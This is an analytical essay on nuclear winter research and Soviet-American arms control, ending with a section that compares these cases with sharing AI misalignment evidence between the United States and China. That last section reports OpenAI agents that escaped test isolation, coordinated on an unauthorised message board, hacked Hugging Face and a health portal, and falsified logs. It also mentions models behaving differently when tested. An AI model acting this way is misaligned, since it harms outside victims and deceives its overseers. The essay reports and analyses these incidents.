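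Gorbachev gave the best-known testimony in a September 2000 interview for Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what’s rotten in Russia* and National Public Radio. He said that Russian and American models had shown that a nuclear war would cause an extremely destructive nuclear winter, and that knowing this "was a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality, to act".

The context weakens this evidence. Gorbachev was by then head of the environmental organisation Green Cross International, and the interviewer had asked him to compare the nuclear danger with environmental decline, two subjects that nuclear winter connects. His "us" might have meant the Soviet leadership or everyone who campaigned against nuclear weapons, and he didn't say which decision the models had stimulated.

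Gorbachev had also mentioned nuclear winter six years earlier, when he talked with the Russian scientist Yuri Smirnov about receiving the nuclear "button" in 1985. According to a Boston Review essay on his nuclear policy, he said he already understood the power of the arsenal and "knew the report on 'nuclear winter'". This remark is more useful evidence because it suggests that he knew of the findings when he took office. That is plausible, since Velikhov had travelled to Britain with him three months before.

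Gorbachev also told Smirnov that a thousandth of the accumulated nuclear power would have been enough to destroy all life on Earth. A thousandth of the arsenals of 1983 was about 50 weapons, or 15 megatons. Sagan's threshold began at 500 warheads, and even Soviet spokesmen, who set the threshold very low, spoke of 100 to 150 megatons. Gorbachev's memory of the findings was imprecise. He may have been speaking loosely, or someone may have given him a harsher version of the theory than the scientists were publishing.

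### What the records from 1986 contain

Notes of Politburo meetings by Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy assistant, give a better idea of how Gorbachev argued at the time. In March 1986 he suggested that the Soviet Union stop fearing SDI, because Washington was counting on that fear to exhaust the country. Before meeting Reagan in Reykjavik that October, he warned that the Soviet Union would lose another arms race because "we are at the limit of our capabilities". None of the Politburo passages that Boston Review quotes mentions nuclear winter.

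Georgy Kornienko, the deputy foreign minister, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who had succeeded Ogarkov, drafted the January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. They worked separately from the other arms control officials and persuaded Gorbachev to adopt the plan. They were unlikely people to propose it, because both came from the group most attached to nuclear parity with the United States. But they thought the United States needed nuclear weapons more than the Soviet Union did, so they had a military reason to propose abolition.

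Gorbachev came closest to the logic of nuclear winter in a conversation with Richard Nixon in the summer of 1986, though it seems more likely that he had radioactive fallout in mind. He said that an arms race could not protect the stronger country, because the weaker one could explode all its weapons on its own territory. That would be suicide, he said, but also "a slow killing for the adversary". Sagan's first-strike argument had similarly relied on harm that no border could stop. But fallout would also kill slowly, and Boston Review connects the remark with Chernobyl, where a reactor had exploded a few months earlier.

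Reagan and Gorbachev declared at their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, that "a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought". An American adviser thought this was a major reversal by Moscow, although the Politburo had agreed on the principle since the 1970s. At Reykjavik the two leaders discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted a ban on testing missile defences in space and Reagan refused. The published accounts of why the talks failed do not mention climate.

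These records have their own weaknesses. Chernyaev's notes are not a verbatim transcript, and he strongly supported disarmament. The Boston Review essay explains Gorbachev's policy mainly through his reforms and idealism, so its author probably chose passages on those subjects. Searching the complete notes and summit transcripts for mentions of nuclear winter would be a fairer test. So would searching the drafts of the January 1986 plan, since Akhromeyev and Kornienko had no need to impress Western audiences when they wrote to each other.

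### Economy, Chernobyl, missile defence and protest

Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and more on the civilian economy, and he believed that he couldn't reform the country during an arms race. But economic strain seems to have made disarmament attractive before it made it unavoidable. After Reykjavik he told the Politburo not to touch the defence budget, and Boston Review dates the serious budgetary pressure to the end of 1988, a year after the INF Treaty.

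SDI may have delayed an agreement more than it helped to produce one. Soviet designers calculated that they could counter it for about a tenth of its cost to the Americans. Until early 1987, Gorbachev still insisted on limiting it, so no treaty was possible as long as Reagan refused. Meanwhile, *Gorbachev’s unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013) reports, Congress restricted SDI to research and development, and the programme began to look less threatening. These events don't support the claim that American pressure forced Moscow to give in, though Gorbachev did use SDI as an argument for ending the arms race.

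The Pershing II was a more immediate worry because it could reach Soviet territory within minutes. In the summer of 1986, leading Soviet military experts proposed getting rid of both the Pershings and the SS-20s, and Gorbachev backed them over the objections of the military establishment. This concern explains the terms of the INF Treaty better than nuclear winter does. The treaty removed a category of missile with a short flight time and left most of the world's warheads in place.

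The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 spread fallout over large parts of the Soviet Union, and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later said that it "tore the blindfold from our eyes". Soviet leaders saw real contamination and had to evacuate people, whereas nuclear winter existed only in models. But Chernobyl can't explain the 1985 testing moratorium or the January 1986 plan, because both came before the accident.

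Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019) argue in *Citizen Scientist* that Gorbachev saw the American freeze movement as a political force that could oppose the weapons industry, which gave him reason to think negotiations might succeed. The movement arguably peaked in June 1982, when about a million people gathered in New York. That was more than a year before the TTAPS announcement, so nuclear winter findings did not start the protests, though they may have given protesters another argument.

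None of these pressures explains why Moscow accepted such unequal terms. Gorbachev agreed to destroy more missiles than Reagan did, and he included the SS-23, which the Soviet Union had tested at a range of only 450 kilometres, below the treaty's minimum. His generals objected. In May 1987 a West German, Mathias Rust, landed a small plane on Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace the defence minister and many senior officers. A leader more attached to the arsenal, facing the same economy and the same Pershings, would probably not have made these concessions.

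### Velikhov and the seismic stations

The best evidence for the contacts view is the monitoring of Soviet nuclear tests. When Gorbachev halted Soviet testing in August 1985, he offered to extend the halt if the United States joined. The Reagan administration refused because it wanted to test new warheads and argued that nobody could verify a halt. At a conference in Copenhagen that October, Velikhov suggested to the American physicist Frank von Hippel that a private organisation might verify it.

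Von Hippel found three candidates. The Reagan administration would not let the US Geological Survey take part, and an international group of parliamentarians could not monitor a moratorium that only one side observed. That left Thomas Cochran's group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, which quickly raised $1 million from American foundations to send seismologists to Kazakhstan.

In July 1986 von Hippel showed Gorbachev why monitoring could work. A Norwegian station had recorded a Soviet explosion of about half a kiloton in September 1979 from some 4,000 kilometres away, during a large earthquake near the Aleutian Islands. The earthquake drowned out the explosion at low frequencies, but an earthquake's signal is weaker at higher frequencies. When analysts looked only at vibrations of 3.2 to 5.2 cycles per second, the explosion stood out clearly. So a country could not count on hiding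 a small test behind an earthquake.

Von Hippel's accounts differ on what exploded. In 2013 he said it was 500 tons of chemical explosive, but he and his co-authors have since called it a small nuclear test. The recording supports his argument about detection either way. The discrepancy shows why inspectors might still want to visit a site, since detecting an explosion doesn't establish that it was nuclear.

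Gorbachev consulted the Politburo about the seismologists only after they had started work. Several members strongly opposed letting foreigners in, and Gorbachev then suggested to Velikhov that they stop the project. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." If the story is accurate, Velikhov changed policy by acting before the opponents could stop him. The only source is Velikhov's recollection, and the story reflects well on him. The minutes of that Politburo meeting could confirm it.

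The monitoring had a clear effect on the US Congress. Edward Markey, one of the House's leading supporters of a test ban, held up the first recording from Kazakhstan in the chamber, and the House voted that August for a conditional halt to testing. But Reagan never joined the moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The project eventually helped end American testing, but it did not produce the INF Treaty.

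Scientists came closer to influencing the INF Treaty in February 1987. Andrei Sakharov, newly released from exile, discussed SDI in his Moscow apartment with von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists. They agreed that the Soviet Union should stop demanding limits on SDI and seize the chance for deep cuts. The KGB had bugged the apartment, and its chief sent Gorbachev a transcript. Someone, presumably Gorbachev, underlined passages, mostly facts about the two sides' forces. Sakharov made the same case publicly three days later.

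Gorbachev separated the INF negotiations from SDI soon afterwards. His adviser Aleksandr Yakovlev had urged him to do so in a memo that same month, and von Hippel acknowledges that others were giving the same advice in private. The scientists may have strengthened a case that Gorbachev was already close to accepting. The transcript shows that their arguments reached his office, which no one has shown for any particular nuclear winter calculation.

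Soviet-American contacts also corrected exaggerated fears. The Pentagon had described a laser site at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan as part of a Soviet missile defence programme. When Velikhov took Americans there in 1989, they found a 20-kilowatt laser and a set of smaller ones, which a weapons expert who saw the photographs called "toys". The United States was then testing a laser of about a megawatt.

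Nuclear winter plays a small part in von Hippel's account of these years. He recalls Sergei Kapitsa, one of Velikhov's deputies, discussing it on American television in 1983 and comparing it to Byron's poem "Darkness", written in the cold summer after the Tambora eruption. Missile defence had first brought the scientists together, so they would probably have met without nuclear winter. But nuclear winter helped to make them better known.

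### What the order of events shows

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan offers to cancel the Pershing II if the Soviet Union scraps comparable missiles |
| March 1983 | Reagan announces SDI |
| 31 October 1983 | Public announcement of the TTAPS findings |
| 23 November 1983 | Soviet negotiators leave the talks on intermediate-range missiles as Pershings reach West Germany |
| March 1985 | Gorbachev takes power |
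| August 1985 | Soviet testing moratorium begins |
| January 1986 | Gorbachev proposes abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000 |
| April 1986 | Chernobyl accident |
| October 1986 | Reykjavik summit |
| February 1987 | Gorbachev stops linking the INF talks to SDI |
| December 1987 | Signing of the INF Treaty |

Soviet negotiators left the talks three weeks after the announcement in Washington. Over the next sixteen months, the leaders Velikhov said he had briefed agreed to new negotiations but offered no concessions comparable to those Gorbachev later made. Knowing about nuclear winter was therefore not enough to change Soviet policy.

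Nuclear winter theory might still have influenced Gorbachev, who was willing to listen and came to power without the older leaders' commitments. It may have convinced him that nuclear weapons were useful only for preventing their own use, but the timing fits equally well with him reaching that conclusion without any climate model. In one exercise he refused to order a retaliatory strike even for training, but horror at killing millions of people would explain that too.

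The most useful discovery would be the report that Gorbachev said he knew. Historians would need to establish who wrote it, when Gorbachev read it and what he wrote in the margins. If he received it before March 1985 and cited it to his colleagues when he asked for cuts, the view that the findings changed policy would be much stronger. The papers of Velikhov's commission on SDI, which were still closed when Boston Review published its essay, could show whether his scientists warned the leadership about climate or only about lasers and costs.

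Military records could provide a better test. Soviet and American war plans from 1983 to 1991 would show whether planners retargeted warheads away from cities or chose targets that would burn less, and whether they gave smoke as the reason. Such a change could have reduced the danger without a treaty, and the public would never have seen it.

### Warheads above and below the threshold

The arsenals did not shrink quickly after Sagan published his threshold. The table compares the combined American and Soviet (later Russian) totals with the bottom of his range. Counting methods differ, so small differences between rows don't mean much.

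| Date | What the figure covers | Warheads | Further cut needed to reach 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Strategic warheads | about 18,000 | 97% |
| 1991 | Long-range forces by START I rules | just over 20,000 | 98% |
| START I limit | Long-range forces by the same rules | 12,000 | 96% |
| 2019 | Deployed warheads | about 4,000 | 88% |
| 2019 | Deployed and stored warheads | about 8,000 | 94% |

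The INF Treaty hardly affected this comparison in 1987, because it dealt with shorter-range missiles. According to figures the US Defense Department declassified in 2010, the whole American stockpile went from about 23,300 warheads in 1983 to 23,600 in 1987 and 19,000 in 1991. In the chart von Hippel and colleagues published, the Soviet stockpile peaked in 1985.

START I was much closer to Gore's Build-Down than to Sagan's proposal. Gore wanted 6,500 warheads on each side by 1997, and the treaty allowed 6,000. He published his plan almost three months before the TTAPS announcement, so a politician could arrive at cuts of this size without knowing about nuclear winter. Sagan complained that continued Build-Down would not bring the arsenals below the threshold until about 2020. In 2019 the deployed warheads alone were still twice the top of his range for that threshold.

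Some of Gorbachev's advisers and their American colleagues did want cuts on Sagan's scale. In February 1987 von Hippel spoke to Gorbachev on behalf of an international meeting of scientists about cutting the stockpiles by 90 percent. Two years earlier he and two colleagues had proposed about 2,000 deployed warheads on each side, roughly the 2019 level. They had considered how many weapons deterrence needed and how to make a first strike less tempting, so it was possible to reach a target close to Sagan's without a climate model.

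Much of the later dismantling was instead meant to keep bombs off the black market. As the Soviet Union fell apart in 1991, the American physicist Thomas Neff worried that unpaid nuclear workers might sell weapons-grade uranium. He suggested diluting it and selling it as fuel for power stations. From 1993 to 2013, Russia turned 500 tons of uranium from about 20,000 warheads into reactor fuel for the United States and earned roughly $17 billion. The programme disposed of more warhead material than either treaty required.

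Sagan's threshold covered every country's weapons, so cuts by Washington and Moscow would not be enough if others kept building. According to von Hippel and colleagues, the world total has probably risen by a few hundred warheads over the past three years because China is expanding its arsenal.

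## What happened when the nuclear winter estimates were revised

In 1983 TTAPS predicted land temperatures of −15 to −25°C after a large nuclear war, about 30 to 40°C below normal. By 1990 the same five scientists put the average summer cooling of land under the smoke at 10 to 20°C. The revised estimates still supported the warning that a major war would ruin harvests far from the fighting, but the claim that 100 megatons could freeze a hemisphere lost most of its scientific support. The revisions can't explain why nuclear winter had so little effect on American policy, because the administration had declined to act on it before most of them appeared.

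### Oceans, seasons, gaps and rain

*Nuclear Winter*, a March 1986 report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the criticism of TTAPS. One criticism was that the model left out the heat that oceans give to land. Sagan had allowed for this heat to reduce the cooling by 30 percent, but three-dimensional models reduced it by more, except deep inside continents.

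TTAPS also used annual averages for sunlight and temperature. Models that included seasons suggested that a January war might have little effect on the Northern Hemisphere's climate if the smoke cleared before spring.

Gaps in the smoke matter more than one might expect. In the base case, an even layer lets through about 7 percent of overhead sunlight. Suppose instead that the same smoke covers only half the area. There it is twice as thick and lets through about half a percent, but the other half gets full sunlight, so the average is

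(0.5% + 100%) ÷ 2 ≈ 50%

Winds would fill many of the gaps in the smoke within weeks. Until then, a region under a thick patch of smoke could have a killing frost even if the average temperature was mild.

Rain was the hardest omission to correct. The GAO found that some scientists expected it to remove so much smoke that no lasting cloud would form, while others expected intense fires to push the smoke above the rain. By 1985 modellers at several American laboratories had begun to simulate smoke moving, heating up and washing out together, and the Physics Today article *Nuclear winter a matter of degrees* cites three such studies. In those simulations, some of the smoke rose above the rain. TTAPS had therefore overstated how cold it would get but may have understated how long the cold would last.

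### The weapons laboratory's own estimate

One of the earliest checks on TTAPS came from Edward Teller's laboratory, Livermore. In *LLNL Study of the Global-Scale Physical Effects of a Nuclear Exchange*, Tarter, MacCracken and colleagues (1983) considered a war with more than 6,000 nuclear explosions. They dated their preliminary findings 15 August, four months before TTAPS appeared in *Science*. According to an account of the study reposted on the website Portside (2024), they expected sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere to fall by 90 percent or more and continental land to cool by up to 30°C.

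These results were somewhat milder than those of TTAPS, since 30°C was a maximum, but the two studies described much the same disaster. Livermore's work was not fully independent, because a draft of TTAPS had been circulating for months, but the laboratory designed warheads and so had good reason to look for mistakes.

The report was for internal use and was not public until 2024. But MacCracken presented a preliminary estimate, *Nuclear War* (1983), at the Erice seminar a few days after the report's date. Aleksandrov presented his Soviet results at the same meeting, so scientists from both countries could compare their estimates before either government had taken a public position.

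### The Academy, the GAO and the 1986 reappraisal

In December 1984 the US National Academy of Sciences published a study funded by the Pentagon. Its committee calculated that a 6,500-megaton war in summer would cool northern land by 10 to 25°C for several weeks. The committee called the theory plausible but would not vouch for any particular number.

The GAO told Congress that the Academy had estimated a temperature drop of 50 to 77°F, which is 28 to 43°C. The Academy's estimate was 10 to 25°C. The GAO seems to have converted those figures as thermometer readings (10°C is 50°F and 25°C is 77°F) instead of as a change in temperature. This overstated the estimate by 18°C at both ends and made it look as severe as the original TTAPS result.

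The GAO described the uncertainties more reliably. Some scientists told its reviewers that narrowing the uncertainties enough to produce widely accepted projections might take five years or longer. The government was spending about $3.5 million a year on the research and planned to raise that to $5.5 million. The administration considered any policy change premature, and the White House science office objected that the GAO was giving the theory more credit than it deserved by discussing policy at all.

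That summer Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, two climate modellers at NCAR, published the best-known revision, *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986). They used a three-dimensional model with oceans, seasons and moving smoke. In their summer simulations, the cooling was closer to the drop from summer to autumn than from summer to winter. They judged human extinction extremely unlikely and saw no plausible threshold for severe effects. But they thought even a short cooling in the growing season could cause famine in countries that no warhead had hit.

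Thompson and Schneider had both worked on nuclear winter from early on, and Schneider had publicly taken the theory seriously. Their reappraisal is therefore more persuasive than a similar paper from a defender of the arms build-up would have been.

### A tenth of the smoke

The better models corrected the physics but still needed someone to tell them how much smoke there would be. That estimate multiplies several uncertain numbers:

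smoke = area burned × fuel per area × share of fuel that becomes smoke × share that escapes the rain

If each of the four is too high by a factor of 1.8, the result is too high by a factor of 1.8⁴, or about 10.5. The table gives the optical depth, calculated with the earlier formula, for the TTAPS base case and for smaller amounts of smoke.

| Smoke (million tons) | Optical depth | Light reaching the ground, Sun overhead | Light reaching the ground, Sun 30° above the horizon |
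|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 2.6 | 7% | 0.6% |
| 112 | 1.3 | 27% | 7% |
| 75 | 0.87 | 42% | 18% |
| 22.5 | 0.26 | 77% | 59% |

With a tenth of the smoke assumed in the TTAPS base case, midday would look hazy instead of nearly dark. Ten times as much smoke could remove only the remaining 7 percent of the light, although it would keep the ground dark for longer. So if the smoke estimate was wrong, the darkness could be much less severe than in the base case, but not much more severe. A fair public summary would have included this.

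Some scientists recognised the problem early. A scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory complained in a memo that the Academy's study put too little emphasis on the uncertainty about emissions from forest and city fires. He thought this uncertainty might be larger than the uncertainty about how smoke particles clump together and wash out.

### The Kuwait oil fires

In January 1991, before Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia. That spring the atmospheric scientists Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew through the smoke and found that the fires were emitting about 3,400 tons of soot a day. Over parts of the Persian Gulf the smoke absorbed 75 to 80 percent of the sunlight. But it was less black than expected, stayed too low to damage the harvests and soon fell out of the air,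 so it probably had no significant effect on the global climate.

Sagan's forecast clearly failed, but the fires were a weaker test of nuclear winter itself. The burning wells were spread over a desert and did not merge into a firestorm. They also produced little soot by the theory's standards. At 3,400 tons a day, they would have taken about four years to release the 5 million tons that later modellers assumed for a small nuclear war. The fires did show that a huge amount of dark smoke can fail to reach the stratosphere, as critics had been saying since 1983.

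### Two estimates of a regional war

Research revived in 2007, when Alan Robock, Owen Toon and colleagues, including Turco and Stenchikov, modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each dropped 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs on the other's cities. They estimated the fuel for the fires from the number of people living near each explosion and concluded that 5 million tons of soot would reach the upper troposphere. In their climate model, sunlight heated the soot, which rose far into the stratosphere and stayed there for years, and the world cooled by a little over 1°C.

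So little soot blocks only a few percent of the sunlight, but even a small loss can cool the planet if it lasts for years. For a war between the United States and Russia, the group assumed 150 million tons of soot and calculated that the planet would cool by an average of 7 to 8°C. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) quotes the group's comparison of this cooling with the coldest part of the last ice age.

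Some evidence suggests that soot can lift itself. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* cites satellite observations that smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 kept rising after it entered the stratosphere. But that smoke weighed only a few hundred thousand tons and was already above the rain, so the observations don't show how much smoke from a burning city would rise the same way.

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the other main American warhead design laboratory, modelled the same regional war and found hardly any cooling. They simulated the fire from one explosion in detail instead of assuming a height for the smoke, then multiplied its soot by 100 and put the result into a climate model. They got about 3.7 million tons of soot, not much less than Robock's group. But only about 0.2 million tons rose above 12 kilometres, and most of the rest soon rained out.

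The two teams differed by about a quarter on how much soot the war would produce, but by a factor of about 25 on how much would rise high enough to affect the climate. Robock and his colleagues replied that Los Alamos had simulated too short a fire in an area with too little to burn, more like an American suburb than the centre of Karachi. The Los Alamos team ran further cases with more fuel and stood by its conclusion.

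A 2020 Livermore study suggested why both results were possible. In its simulations, smoke from fires with little fuel stayed low and washed out, while smoke from fires with much more fuel reached the stratosphere and cooled the world for several years. Surveys of what could burn in real cities would therefore do more to settle the dispute than another climate model.

### From cooling to famine

In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues used the soot estimates in models of crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would have too little food two years after a war if international trade stopped.

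| War | Soot (million tons) | People without enough food |
|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small warheads | 5 | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger warheads | 47 | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia, 4,400 warheads | 150 | 5.3 billion |

The smallest estimate depends heavily on the assumption about trade. World crop calories fall by only about 7 percent over the first five years, so most of the 255 million would go hungry because food did not reach them. Governments could prevent many of those deaths by continuing to export food. That would help much less in the largest case, where crop production falls by around 90 percent. All three estimates assume the soot reaches the upper atmosphere, so if the Los Alamos team is right, the smallest falls close to zero.

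### The American review of 2025

Congress asked for a new assessment in a defence law for 2021, and the National Academies published it as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The Academies' committee saw classified work on smoke estimates but did no modelling itself. It proposed that future studies use wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, and a single explosion. Many earlier studies had assumed far larger arsenals than exist today, and some had assumed that a country would fire all its warheads. The committee thought it more realistic to assume that a country would fire about half.

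It found that uncertainty grows at every step from the explosion to the harvest, and is greatest about the fires, their emissions and how societies would react. So the smoke estimate that had worried the Livermore scientist in the 1980s was still one of the weakest parts of the theory. According to Ross, scientists agree that the world would cool substantially if large amounts of soot got high enough, but they disagree about whether it would get that high.

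Ross says that since the 1980s university scientists have tended to warn of severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have tended to doubt it. He clearly sympathises with the universities. The pattern is real, but Livermore's studies of 1983 and 2020 don't fit it well, and neither does the reappraisal from NCAR, a civilian centre. His complaint that the laboratories don't work with their critics is harder to answer. If the two groups ran each other's fire scenarios through their own models, they could find out which assumption makes their results differ. American and Soviet modellers missed the same opportunity in 1984.

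Ross also reports that Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos climate scientist, spoke to the committee in 2023. While urging scientists to be even-handed, Dubey mentioned the fear of not using nuclear weapons and said that the United States was open-minded and driven by science but "other nations aren't". He seems to have worried that a warning might restrain only the side that believed it. That risk would be lower if both sides had checked the evidence.

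### How the nuclear powers voted on a new UN study

In 2024 Ireland and New Zealand proposed that the United Nations set up an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. A General Assembly committee approved the proposal on 1 November by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it as *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) on 24 December by 136 to 3, with 29 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* reports how the nuclear powers voted in the committee.

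| Country | Committee vote | Assembly vote |
|---|---|---|
| China | For | For |
| Britain, France, Russia | Against | Against |
| India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan | Abstained | Abstained |
| United States | Abstained | None recorded |

Britain argued that everyone already knew the consequences would be devastating, according to The Guardian's *UK says it voted against UN nuclear war panel*. That is true of the explosions themselves, but credible estimates of the climate effects of one regional war range from almost no cooling to a decade of it. France and Britain reportedly lobbied other NATO members to vote no, but Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Norway were among those that voted in favour.

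In the 1980s Soviet officials promoted the idea of nuclear winter around the world, but in 2024 Russia voted against studying it. The science had not become obviously weaker, so the change probably had more to do with Russia's interests. We would expect this reversal if the propaganda view were right, although one vote is weak evidence.

The resolution gave the panel 21 seats and asked it to cover climate, radiation, health, farming and the economy. The panel's scope includes fallout, which the American review left out. The panel first met in September 2025. In April 2026 the UN's disarmament chief spoke of twenty members and said she expected the final report in 2027 (Nakamitsu, 2026, *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*). Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the assessment as still under way in November.

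The panel could damage its own credibility. The Japan Times reported that after the first meeting Masao Tomonaga, a physician and Nagasaki survivor who is one of the deputy chairs, told reporters the panel hoped to show "that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race". None of the estimates above predicts extinction. A government that opposed the panel could quote his remark as evidence that the panel had reached its conclusion before starting work.

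### Did overstatement discredit the warning?

In November 1986, Seitz (1986) declared the theory dead in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, published in the Wall Street Journal. He opened with Sagan's statement that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence. Reason magazine's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) compared the way the theory's promoters had publicised it to stock-market manipulation. They had announced the theory more than seven weeks before other scientists could read the paper in *Science*.

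The critics included people who wanted disarmament, so overstatement did some damage among potential allies. George Rathjens of MIT, who later led Pugwash, called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) quotes him and the climatologist Kerry Emanuel, who wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that the subject had become notorious for its "lack of scientific integrity".

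But the same article exaggerates how far the estimates fell. It compares the TTAPS results for a Soviet-American war with Robock's results for a war between India and Pakistan with about a hundredth as many warheads. For a large war, Robock's group still predicts freezing summers in parts of the northern continents.

The order of events also counts against the claim. By March 1986, months before Thompson and Schneider's reappraisal and Seitz's obituary for the theory, the administration had decided that policy changes were premature. Its stated reason was uncertainty, which a more modest announcement would not have removed. More careful claims might have kept the respect of scientists like Emanuel, but little evidence suggests that they would have changed American policy. The falling estimates did not prevent the INF Treaty either. Retro Report notes that the gravest predictions had begun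 to soften before Reagan and Gorbachev signed it.

The overstatement probably did more harm later. By 1991 Sagan was well known for one alarming forecast, and his critics could now point to a second, about Kuwait, that had plainly failed. Hardly any new climate modelling of nuclear war appeared for more than a decade afterwards. The end of the Cold War explains much of that gap, and nobody has separated its effect from that of the overstatement. Rejection letters from funding agencies in the 1990s would help to do so, if they gave reasons.

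### Would a weaker effect still have justified restraint?

Crops can fail without freezing weather. If 1°C of cooling could nearly end wheat growing in Canada, as Sagan wrote, then 10°C of cooling in July would destroy most northern harvests, whether it was called nuclear winter or nuclear autumn. MacCracken, who came from the laboratory best known for criticising the theory, still expected environmental disruption to add significantly to the disaster, as he wrote in *The Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The revised estimates gave countries outside the war nearly as much reason as the original ones to want the superpowers to avoid it.

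The case is weaker for particular policies. Sagan's target for cutting arsenals loses its justification if there is no threshold. The revisions also weakened his argument against a first strike, because an attacker who believed the 1986 models could have struck in January to limit the climate effects. In modern models the soot lasts through several summers, so that timing would not help, but it would if the Los Alamos results are right.

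Harm that nobody disputes can also be a reason for restraint. In the smallest war that Xia and her colleagues modelled, the explosions alone kill about 27 million people, and that number would be the same even if no soot reached the stratosphere.

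## What the two cases suggest about shared misalignment evidence

Evidence that AI systems are misaligned resembles the fallout findings in some ways and the nuclear winter findings in others. Developers can already count small failures, much as chemists measured strontium-90 in milk. But nobody can observe a catastrophe in advance, so estimates of its likelihood depend on disputed assumptions, as the nuclear winter estimates did. Rivals could probably agree fairly soon that failures happen. They would find it much harder to agree on how dangerous the failures are, or to trust each other to act on them. The talks that the United States and China began in September 2026 have not got that far.

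### Comparing AI with nuclear weapons

In May 2023 hundreds of prominent AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objected that likening AI to the sudden effects of a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It called nuclear winter a better comparison, because AI could disrupt connected systems in complex and uncertain ways, for example through disinformation, political polarisation and synthetic media.

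The essay is right about the uncertainty, but its examples are more like fallout, because researchers can study disinformation while it is spreading. Most of these harms also aren't misalignment, since someone can spread lies with an AI system that does exactly what its developers intended. Misalignment includes both dangers that people can examine today, through records of agents breaking rules during tests, and dangers that exist only in arguments and models, such as a large-scale loss of human control.

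Any nuclear comparison has serious weaknesses. Measuring fallout does not change it, but an AI system may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Governments owned the bombs, while private companies build most advanced AI and earn money from it. A country can give up some warheads without losing medical research or software, so restraint may mean giving up more with AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

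These differences matter less for the narrower question of what rivals can safely tell each other. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues asked whether each kind of joint research might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They thought the most suitable subjects were ways to verify what a developer is doing and shared protocols for handling AI safely. Both let rivals work on a common danger without teaching each other to build better models.

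### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by the American developer OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and data. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had not meant them to attack a real company. In August, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an outside investigation. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* adds that the agents falsified logs to try to hide their activity.

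The attack counts as misalignment because the agents used means that OpenAI had not intended, but it doesn't show that they had any lasting hostile aim. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. The evidence that the attack happened is unusually good, because the victim disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, and outside investigators then examined the records.

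The attack is much weaker evidence of how often agents will do such things. Seven hundred out of 1,200 is 58 percent, but the agents were exchanging messages, so the attack is statistically closer to a single event than to 700 independent choices. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how many similar tests had ended without an attack.

### Five points of comparison

| Question | Fallout | Nuclear winter | Misalignment |
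|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure the harm before a catastrophe? | Contamination yes, number of victims no | Only parts of it, such as smoke from large fires | Small failures yes, chance of catastrophe no |
| Does it fall on whoever causes it? | Partly, along with everyone else | Yes, even after an unanswered first strike | Sometimes; small failures may hurt only outsiders |
| Can a rival confirm it independently? | Yes, from its own milk and rain | Partly, but the smoke estimates had a common source | Yes in its own models, with difficulty in another developer's |
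| Is there a remedy that keeps the advantage? | Yes, testing underground | Partly, with smaller warheads or fewer city targets | For poor containment yes, for the model's own tendencies perhaps not |
| Can rivals check compliance? | Yes, from outside each other's territory | Numbers of missiles yes, targets no | Mostly not, without access to the developer |

The rows on confirmation and remedies matter most for shared evidence. A Chinese laboratory doesn't need OpenAI's permission to find out whether its own agents break out of tests. If they do, it has its own evidence of the danger, as Soviet scientists did when they measured fallout in Soviet milk. Soviet instruments could also detect debris from American bombs, but a Chinese laboratory has no comparable way to examine a model that OpenAI is still developing, and failures inside a company may leave no trace outside it.

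Harm from small failures also spreads less widely than fallout did. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face and, according to VOA, an Australian government health data portal. Neither victim was Chinese. In the payoff model used earlier, a rival has reason to want restraint only if it expects some of the harm to reach it. The Hugging Face attack could persuade Chinese officials that a hospital or power company in China could be next, but they may see little reason to act if they conclude that American companies will mostly damage each other and US allies.

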